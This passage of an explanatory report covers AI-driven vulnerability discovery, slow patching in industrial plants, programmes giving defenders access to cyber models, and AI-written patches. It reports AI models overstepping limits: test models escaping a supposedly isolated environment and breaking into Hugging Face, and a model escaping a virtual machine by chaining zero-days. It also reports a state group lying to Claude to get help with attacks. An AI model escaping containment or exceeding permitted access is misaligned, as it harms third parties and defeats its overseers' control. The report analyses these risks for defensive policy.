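| 180 days | Day 2 | 99% | 88 days |
| 30 days | Day 2 | 93% | 13 days |

If AI brings the exploit forward from day 30 to day 2, average exposure rises by about 25 days. If operators then cut the updating time from 180 days to 30, average exposure falls by 75 days. Attackers would gain little from more speed, because an exploit on day 0 would give an average of 90 days, only two more than an exploit on day 2. In this example, almost all the remaining room for improvement is in how quickly operators update.

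The formula works only if the exploit arrives between the release of the patch and the last update. Often it arrives before the patch. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) reports that this fell from about 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in the 2026 edition of Mandiant's estimate, so attacks began a week before disclosure on average. When the exploit comes before the patch, every device is exposed from the start, and the average exposure is half the updating time plus the attackers' head start. With 180 days of updating and a week's head start, that is 97 days.

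Thapa and colleagues, however, found no noticeable drop in the time between disclosure and attack. Both findings could be right, because greater use of zero-days would lower Mandiant's average even if attackers took as long as ever to exploit flaws they learned about from disclosures.

The formula also ignores that updates arrive unevenly and that some devices never get them. It treats a pump controller and a lobby display as equally important, and doesn't account for the way one unpatched machine can let an intruder into a whole network. It also measures opportunities to attack, most of which attackers don't take. Of roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The average is useful for comparing faster and slower updating,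 but it can't predict how many break-ins will follow.

### Why industrial plants patch late

For operational technology, 180 days may be optimistic. The security company Palo Alto Networks points out that some plants plan a shutdown only once or twice a year. A patch released just after an annual shutdown may not be installed for nearly twelve months.

Operators usually can't start fixing a flaw alone. In *ICSPatch*, Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2022) explain that suppliers often build control programs with their own private tools, so plants depend on them for patches. Loading a patch also normally means restarting the controller, so the researchers developed a way to change a program in the controller's memory while it keeps running. They tried it on 24 deliberately flawed programs, which is encouraging, but an engineer would want much more evidence before using it on a live chemical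 plant.

Safety testing takes time for good reasons. If an update delays a computer's response by half a second, an office worker would be annoyed, but an industrial controller could close a valve too late. The supplier can test the controller in general, but only the operator can test it with the sensors, pumps and older software at its own site.

Some equipment has no patch to install. Plants keep machines running long after the supplier stops supporting them, because replacing them would require a long shutdown or an expensive redesign. Even for newer products, Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the industrial security company's latest annual review, reports that 25% of the advisories it examined offered neither a patch nor any other remedy.

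In 2021, the security firm Claroty disclosed a flaw in Rockwell Automation controllers that lets an attacker connect to them remotely and load malicious code. Rockwell concluded that a patch could not fix the flaw, so the controllers stay exposed unless customers take the other precautions it recommended, such as keeping them off the internet as far as possible.

In April 2026, a joint warning from the FBI and five other US government bodies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, described attacks on internet-facing controllers, including Rockwell's. Another security company, Tenable, notes that CISA has linked the 2021 flaw to this campaign, although the warning doesn't mention the flaw. Nobody has confirmed that attackers used it against Minnesota water systems in July.

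Researchers who scan the internet for industrial equipment keep finding old flaws. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) covered 15 common industrial protocols and found known flaws that had gone unpatched for years, which it attributes to a widespread reluctance to patch. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) found at least one known vulnerability in most of the exposed devices it examined, and raised the possibility that patching them might be too difficult in practice. Both scans covered only equipment left reachable from the internet, whose owners are probably less careful than average.

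### What works without a patch

Much of the protection for a plant doesn't depend on patches at all. In CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, four US agencies recommend basic measures that would also help against flaws nobody has found yet. For the hypothetical water utility, they would work like this:

- **Removing internet exposure.** The utility takes its pump controllers off the public internet, so that an attacker can't find them with a search tool and connect directly. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) relays the same advice to water companies, with a secure gateway and firewall in front of the controllers.
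- **Stronger login.** Staff replace factory passwords. Engineers who have to work remotely use an encrypted connection and a second proof of identity, so a stolen password isn't enough.
- **Segmentation.** The utility separates the pump network from the office network and lets only necessary data pass between them. Someone who breaks into the billing system then still has another barrier to get through.
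- **Manual fallback.** Staff practise running the pumps by hand. This doesn't keep anyone out, but it could turn a week without water into a few hours of disruption.

A utility can also filter traffic to a vulnerable controller to block known attacks, which vendors call virtual patching. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, recommends this for plants that can't shut down. Somebody has to describe an attack before a filter can block it, and a capable model might find a variation that gets through.

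Dragos estimates that only 3% of the industrial flaws it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. Operators could handle 71% with other protections or at the next maintenance stop, and could leave 27% alone. Dragos sells advice of this kind, and stronger models may have since made some of the less urgent flaws easier to exploit. Still, based on its figures, a plant probably doesn't have to install every patch at once to be reasonably safe.

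Segmenting a network means redesigning it, and a utility with remote pumping stations can't easily give up remote access. But segmentation also helps against flaws that haven't been discovered yet, which patches can't be written to fix.

### What can go wrong in a hurry

In October 2026, US officials urged organisations to fix serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On 17 November, the NSA's internal network for classified communications went down. The NSA said only that there had been "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its most important capabilities still worked. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages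 are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Three days after the outage, the network appeared to be working again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

The NSA failure came in a week of outages at airlines, banks and technology companies, but the evidence doesn't show that AI-driven patching caused all of them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started to install over the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that each failure had a different cause, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026).

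There is pressure to patch quickly, though. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, the chief technology officer of a security company, told the paper's news agency that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches also tend to change the parts of a system that everything else relies on.

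Such failures can be very expensive. In July 2024, a faulty routine update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. The update was not a patch for a vulnerability, but it spread quickly to machines that depended on the software. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites a *Guardian* article that reported an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the largest US companies.

In May, Anthropic advised organisations to shorten the time they spend testing and installing patches. That is sensible for an office mail server, where staff can usually restore the old version the same day. The choice is harder for a plant. Suppose, for illustration, that an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping a town's pumps for a day, and that attackers have a 0.5% chance of doing the same before the next planned shutdown. The utility should then wait for that shutdown to install the update,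 and disconnect the controller from the internet in the meantime. If attackers are already using the flaw against that type of controller, the 0.5% could easily become 10%, and an emergency shutdown to install the patch may be safer.

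## Who should get the strongest cyber models first, and on what terms?

Companies and volunteers whose code runs inside many other organisations have the best claim to the strongest cyber models, because one fix from them can protect thousands of operators. Anthropic chose its first partners largely on that basis. OpenAI has admitted many more organisations and promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with little money, but it keeps its least restricted models for a smaller group. Small utilities and independent researchers often get less access. Countries without their own developer depend on decisions that American companies and officials can reverse within days.

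### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means deciding who gets an AI model's hacking abilities, and how much of them, so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer that considers only how criminals might misuse a model will tend to withhold it from everyone, including hospitals and software suppliers. Attackers may still get similar abilities from an open-weight model or by stealing a restricted one, and defenders would then have weaker tools than the attackers.

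How strictly a developer should limit access depends on what the model can do, what the developer is trying to achieve, and who would use the model. The developer should favour users who protect something important, or whose work protects many others, as long as they can keep the model secure. The three broad approaches overlap, and a developer can combine them.

| Approach | When it fits | Example |
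|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model adds little to what attackers already have | Early access and funding for companies that build security products for infrastructure |
| Manage access | Misuse could do real harm, but many defenders need the model | Vetted researchers write exploits for open-source software under monitoring, or a small group of major security firms hunts for flaws together |
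| Deny by default | The model could give its user something close to a state's hacking abilities | A government or developer keeps the model to itself and runs test attacks for other organisations |

Managed access needs identity checks, technical controls and staff, all of which slow adoption. Denying access by default is safer but helps very few defenders unless the developer also releases weaker tools made from the same model.

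In the hypothetical water utility example, the volunteers who maintain the sensor library need a model that can find the missing check and help fix it. The supplier of the pump program needs one that can test the corrected version. The utility mainly needs to know whether it runs the affected program and how to protect the pumps until the next planned shutdown, so it can probably manage with a weaker model. It might gain more from a test attack by outside experts than from its own access to a frontier model, although the experts would have to be very careful around live pumps.

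### One request, two purposes

Suppose the pump program's supplier asks a model for a working exploit against the sensor library so that it can test the patch. A criminal who wants to stop the pumps could make the same request. Asking for a reason doesn't help much, because a criminal can lie, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did to Claude.

Models sometimes offer a compromise when they refuse a request. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organisations joining its access programme, includes a sample refusal in which the model won't build an exploit but offers a program that checks for the flaw. That may be enough for a utility, but it is less useful to a researcher who has to convince a maintainer that an attack would work.

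A filter that judges only the text of requests will therefore make many mistakes, and most of them may fall on defenders. For example, if 100 of 10,000 requests for exploits came from attackers, a filter that stopped 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stopped 10% of everyone else's would block 90 malicious requests and 990 legitimate ones. In a vetted group, attackers might send only 5 of every 10,000 requests. If the developer switched the filter off for that group, it would block no defenders and let through 5 malicious requests, compared with the 10 that got past the filter. These numbers are invented, and the comparison doesn't account for the possibility that a vetted attacker could do far more damage with each request. But it shows why vetting users can work better than judging only the text of their requests.

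In April 2026, OpenAI shifted away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). When OpenAI introduced its trusted access scheme earlier that year, it warned that its automated monitors might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that refusals were still a common complaint across frontier models in August.

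OpenAI measured the problem that month with a test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each model completed:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, with the safeguards that ordinary users face: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol, with the lower tier of trusted access: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialised model: 57.3%
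- GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the higher tier: 95.0%

The lower tier made almost no difference here because it removes only the separate system that screens requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still leads it to refuse most advanced requests. This result is weak evidence about everyday work such as reviewing code, where the lower tier may help much more. The test also measured only whether the model would answer, not how good its answers were. Still, an impostor who passes vetting for the higher tier will meet very few refusals, so the vetting has to be good.

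### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began near the strict end. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The rest were more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the named partners supply technology that other companies build on. Anthropic also gave access to competitors, since Google and Microsoft make AI models too.

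Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits last for the "research preview" rather than until a fixed date. The listed price was $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 for every million that it writes. At about ten tokens a line, it costs $250 for the model to read a million-line program once. A thorough search for vulnerabilities costs far more, because the model reads the same code many times and writes long chains of reasoning about it.

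In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which had few participants in the first group. If Anthropic didn't raise the total credits, the average per participant fell from about $2 million to $500,000, although a hospital network would presumably need less than Microsoft.

The main test for joining was how much damage an attack on the organisation's code could do. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose a first group, since a fix at a large supplier reaches all its customers. But the test excludes almost every individual water utility, and probably the supplier in the invented example, whose pump program might run in a few hundred towns. An attacker could harm all of those towns while affecting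 far fewer than 100 million people.

New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. The June announcement doesn't list the requirements or explain how the company monitors partners' use, so an outsider can't judge how easily an intruder at one of the 200 organisations could use the model. A government that wanted to rely on the arrangement could reasonably ask for the list of requirements and an explanation of the monitoring.

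Anthropic always intended the programme to grow. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and planned to expand its existing Cyber Verification Program so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. At the time, it said that it did not have safeguards good enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did.

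Anthropic has since moved to offering one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, describes the latest pair. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A utility can therefore use the underlying model today through Fable, and it needs approval only for work that Fable's safeguards block.

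### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme is larger and has more levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal security staff in April 2026 and briefed state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and split access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for riskier work, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable or attacking one's own network as a test.

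The names of the tiers hide an important detail, which is that Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models. These were OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
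| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that completed every run of AISI's hardest range, but gets the same refusals as any other customer. This roughly follows the differential access approach, which places tighter limits on stronger models. As a result, a small operator that starts with Blue, as OpenAI advises most teams to do, gets extra freedom only on weaker models.

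**Checks on individuals.** An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. A password or a key stored on a phone isn't enough. Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could also have Red, but by late November it allowed this only as an exception and took no new applications.

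An organisation applying to OpenAI for access fills in a form, and an outside company, Persona, checks that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable, considering the risks, the intended work and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Paying OpenAI or having a contract with it doesn't guarantee approval. Red requires every user to log in through the organisation's own central system. GPT-6 Cyber normally also accepts requests only from internet addresses the organisation has registered.

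These checks establish identity much better than purpose. OpenAI asks what defensive work an applicant plans to do, requires legal promises, and allows tests only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. It can't easily confirm that permission for each request, so it also monitors use and has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its safety overview. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, checks in with OpenAI more often when somebody asks for high-risk actions.

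Vetting can also go wrong for honest users. OpenAI says in its help pages that it fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised, but the account holders had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. These limits may stop attackers from learning how to pass, but they could leave a researcher locked out halfway through an investigation. OpenAI could easily let users appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

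Defenders also worry about what a developer does with their data. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that they were training a future competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Storage may matter more to an operator than training, because a list of unpatched holes in a power company's network would be valuable to anyone who broke into OpenAI. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which organisations must request separately.

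### The $1 billion commitment

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help defenders who can't afford this kind of work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with small security budgets. The offer started in the United States. A week before the pledge, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, had signed an open letter asking frontier developers to provide responsible access and practical support (Coker, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, 2026).

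In one place the announcement describes the $1 billion as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as covering only subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. The credit probably costs OpenAI well under $1 billion, because it can supply its own models for less than it charges customers. Recipients can't spend the credit on a new firewall, a replacement controller or an engineer's wages. This isn't a reason to dismiss the offer, since a developer can give away its models more easily than anything else, but a government shouldn't count it as $1 billion towards fixing infrastructure.

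OpenAI wants defenders to use up the money within six months, or by about the start of March 2027, which works out at more than $5 million a day. The deadline makes sense if attackers will soon have similar models, but it may favour organisations that already have staff who can run large scans over those the commitment is mainly for. A town that takes four months to get a contract through its council could miss most of the six-month period. OpenAI's request form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee eligibility, funding or a particular timetable.

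Some of the support had already started. After the summer's attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, plus access and technical help. It says teams used this to review code and settings, write patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. Alongside the September commitment, it announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings among thousands of American public bodies. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water defenders training and hands-on help along with the models.

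The following week, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the standard commercial price. These entities can also apply for Red, but at full price. A city-run water department may well qualify for the Blue offer, while a privately owned utility has to go through the ordinary review.

By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, with thousands of users. That is about ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. But the total includes cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, so it doesn't show how many run pumps or hospitals. It would help to know how much of the $1 billion each type of operator has used.

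### Who is left out

A system that favours large suppliers most obviously leaves out small operators. They can still benefit without using the models themselves, because a fix that Microsoft makes will reach a village clinic's computers along with everyone else's. This works less well for specialised equipment. If the maker of a water controller has neither early access nor the staff to use it, its customers gain very little from fixes to web browsers.

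Many small utilities also rely on contractors, but Daybreak's ordinary terms let approved users do security work only for their own organisation. Companies that want to serve customers must join a separate partner programme, which had produced more than 35 products and services by September. The restriction is reasonable, since otherwise one approved firm could resell access to anybody. But it makes those partners important, because a rural water district is more likely to buy a service from a familiar local firm than to complete OpenAI's application. A developer could commit to approving, in each region, some firms that already look after small utilities.

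Independent researchers also lose out. They find many of the flaws that companies fix, often in products that large firms ignore. Blue gives them some help, but they can't apply for the models that write exploits. OpenAI has a reason for caution. An organisation has a legal identity, an administrator and something to lose if an employee misuses the model, while an individual with a verified passport may have less at stake. As a compromise, developers could let researchers use the strongest models in a closed, supervised environment, with open-source code to test but no internet access. This would cost more to run than an identity check, but it seems better than losing the researchers' work.

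### What wider access risks

A criminal can bypass the vetting by taking over an approved account, such as a hospital technician's. OpenAI's physical keys make this considerably harder, because a fake login page that captures the technician's password can't copy the key. But the keys don't stop an intruder who already controls the technician's computer, or an employee who decides to misuse the model. The restriction on internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber also helps against account theft, but not against someone inside the building.

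Theft of the model itself is a separate problem. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic or one of three cloud services and never hold a copy of its parameters, so adding partners doesn't create more places to steal them from. It does let more people collect the model's answers and train another model on them. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a report from 30 September 2026 on how the company disrupted a coordinated campaign of this kind. Limiting the volume of requests and monitoring for unusual patterns can help, though a legitimate scan of a large program also involves a huge number of requests.

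A model used by an honest defender can also enter systems it was not meant to access. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards got out of what the company believed was an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the models did not go rogue but pursued the goal they had been given, after people had removed the safeguards and failed to enforce any boundary. Even on their account, a utility could be harmed if its AI agent, while testing the billing system, found a forgotten connection to the pumps and tried that too.

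OpenAI responded by including a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so that the model would learn to stay within the limits a user sets. It also advises Daybreak users to keep the models away from live systems and the open internet, and to have risky actions reviewed before they happen. Large security firms routinely take these precautions, but a small operator may not be able to. That is a better reason to withhold the least restricted models from a small operator than suspicion about its motives.

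Developers have to compare the risks of wider access with what attackers will have anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking tasks suggests a similarly short head start for defenders. If vetting takes three months, a defender could lose half of that lead or more. So strict checks make most sense in the first weeks after a new model appears, and a developer should loosen them on a published schedule as comparable open-weight models arrive. OpenAI has done something like this by giving Blue users fewer refusals on its older models, but it has not committed to dates for the newer ones.

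### Countries without a developer

Users can also lose access to a company's models because its government intervenes. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. They became available again on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

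Two researchers at the University of Surrey in England argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that dependence on foreign models is therefore a security weakness. They don't think most countries can solve this by training their own models, because the cost of the leading ones multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They recommend instead that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their borders, keep open-weight models as a backup, share resources with neighbours, train specialists and continue to fix basic security problems.

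A negotiated guarantee of continued access would be the most relevant promise for a developer to make, but a company can't promise to disobey its own government, so the US government would have to sign it too. The guarantee might require a period of notice before any cut-off, or exempt named power companies and hospitals in allied countries. An open-weight backup needs nobody's permission, and it looks stronger now than when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote. They had results for Kimi K3, which in July never reached the top level on a test where the best closed models did so on about half of the tasks. By November, its successor was performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges. The backup would mean relying on Chinese developers, which many governments will dislike, and Woodward and Rogoyski call it more politically exposed than people assume.

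Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from basic failings, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI said it would give the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak, through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecoms. The access is free and uses GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on one by the BBC. OpenAI had already announced the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, so Ukraine was offered good tools for finding and fixing flaws, but not the best that existed.

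Jamie MacColl, of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that large technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. He added that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. Having several suppliers gives Ukraine some protection if one company stops supplying it, but much less against a US government order, which could apply to all the American companies at once.

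## How could developers help find, report and repair flaws at scale?

A developer can probably help most by sending a tested patch with every flaw it reports and by paying people to help get the patch accepted and installed. AI models already do much of the searching, and in a 2025 contest they submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. People still have to decide whether a flaw matters, whether a patch suits the project and when to install it. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits supply some of those people through a programme called Patch the Planet. By early November 2026, maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the issues reported through the programme, about twice the share for Anthropic's open-source reports. The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but the clearinghouse can't order anyone to repair flaws, and there is little public evidence of what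 it has achieved.

### Who does what in a repair

The last column of this table lists things a developer could promise a government. Developers already do some of them.

| Step | What models do | What people still do | What a developer could commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the code | Find the parts of a program that handle outside input | Decide which software matters most to infrastructure | Scanning a list of libraries from equipment suppliers |
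| Scan it | Read the code and test it with malformed input | Set goals and limits | Computing credits |
| Reproduce the flaw | Build an input that triggers it | Check the result | A secure place to run exploits |
| Judge severity | Suggest a rating | Correct it for how the software is really used | Expert triage before reporting |
| Write and test a patch | Write the change and run the tests | Decide whether the change suits the project | A tested patch with each report |
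| Report it | Draft the report and spot duplicates | Agree on a pace, then accept or reject the patch | Paid maintainers, engineers on loan |
| Confirm installation | Search software inventories for the old version | Install the new one, often at a planned stop | Following up with suppliers until they ship the fix |

### Choosing and scanning the code

A scan does the most good in code that many important systems share. Anthropic's dashboard includes some projects of this kind. Claude found high-severity flaws in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data, and in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health data. But a library's code doesn't show how many water utilities depend on it. Suppliers of pump software may know, so a government could ask them for a list of such libraries and ask a developer to scan them. Anthropic has committed to scanning any open-source package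 it adopts, but this helps a power company only if the company uses the same packages.

Models search for flaws partly by reading code and partly by running it. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. For the hypothetical utility's sensor library, a fuzzer would try messages with false lengths until one made it crash. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete fuzzing setup for a heavily reviewed C library in less than a day. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

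The engineers also had models search for variants of old flaws, since a programmer who made a mistake in one place may have made it elsewhere. A third method, differential testing, gives the same input to several programs that should behave identically and flags any difference. Connecting the programs used to require a lot of tedious code, which the model now writes. This method found several problems in how cryptographic libraries handle the certificates that prove a website's identity.

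Finding and patching a flaw early can disable attacks that others have already prepared. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company found a Firefox flaw during safety tests, and that Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Five of the six entries registered to attack Firefox were then withdrawn. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch, which suggests that several teams had been relying on the same flaw.

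### Reproducing a flaw and judging how serious it is

A suspected flaw is unconfirmed until someone triggers it, which models can often but not always do themselves. When OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel, it identified hundreds of issues and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. Of these, 24 let an ordinary user take control of the machine.

These demonstrations have to be run in a safe place. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to contain risky software. The model got out three times, and the third time it found three zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and combined them into a working exploit. A volunteer with a laptop can't easily guard against that, so developers should offer a secure testing service along with the model.

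Experts then check the result. Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before it went to a maintainer, and Anthropic uses six outside firms to review findings. By November 2026, those firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the share of useful findings is lower.

Models are worse at judging severity. Trail of Bits reports that without guidance, they rate everything as critical. The right rating depends on facts that may not be in the code, such as whether a stranger can reach the faulty function or only an administrator. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI-written reports were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

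The maintainers of a widely used Python cryptography library documented what their code does and does not protect against, which sharply reduced false alarms. AI developers could pay for every important project to write such a document, and anyone who later scanned the code could use it, including competing AI developers.

Good ratings matter more as reports increase, as participants noted at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which assigns catalogue numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities. They stressed that a longer list of flaws doesn't automatically mean more risk. For the hypothetical utility, a moderate flaw in an internet-facing controller could easily be more urgent than a critical flaw in a program it never runs.

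### How good are AI-written patches?

A patching system typically proposes a change, rebuilds the program, checks that the original input no longer triggers the flaw, and runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the system uses the error messages to try again.

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

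DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any piece of work that scored, such as proving that a flaw exists or linking a patch to the right flaw, so this is not the cost of a patch. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing in total, including $82,000 on AI models, and patched 54 flaws, both planted and real. That is roughly $6,600 per patched flaw. This overstates the computing cost for a single team, because the teams often repeated each other's work, but it also leaves out the two years of engineering that went into the systems. Even so, a frontier developer could afford it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final.

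*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the competing teams' code and the organisers' records. To count as correct, a patch had to stop the attack inputs that all the teams had found and keep the program working. For most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches passed. Two teams had pass rates of only 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of invalid patches on a few challenges. Both also let their systems patch some suspected flaws they hadn't triggered. This can work, since three of the 11 patches for real flaws were made this way, but a maintainer has good reason to want the flaw reproduced first.

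The contest's results are weaker evidence about industrial equipment. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The systems also found six real flaws in C, the language of much embedded equipment, but patched none of them. The scoring left out FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, a networking library for such devices, because nobody had prepared the test programs that fuzzing needs. Both are closer to the software in a pump controller than most of the software that was scored. A developer's engineers could usefully write the missing test programs, and the models of 2026 can do much of that work.

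Reliability was a bigger problem than skill for some teams. Zhang and colleagues think one challenge, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another team's system sent more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, so many that a maintainer who received them would stop reading.

Today's models are much stronger than those in the contest, and their patches now go to real projects. By early November, Trail of Bits had written 679 patches under Patch the Planet, and maintainers had accepted 472 (70%). The other 207 were still open, so either maintainers had rejected none or the tally leaves out rejected patches. One maintainer said the patches needed only minor changes, although Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

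An accepted patch can still break something months later. Trail of Bits has published tools that check AI-written fixes for side effects. Nobody seems to have tracked a large set of accepted AI-written patches for long enough to compare them with human-written ones. A developer could track its own patches this way and publish the failures. The results would matter a great deal to a plant that can install updates only once a year.

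### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches. Checking reports uses up that time, and a false report can take as long to check as a real one.

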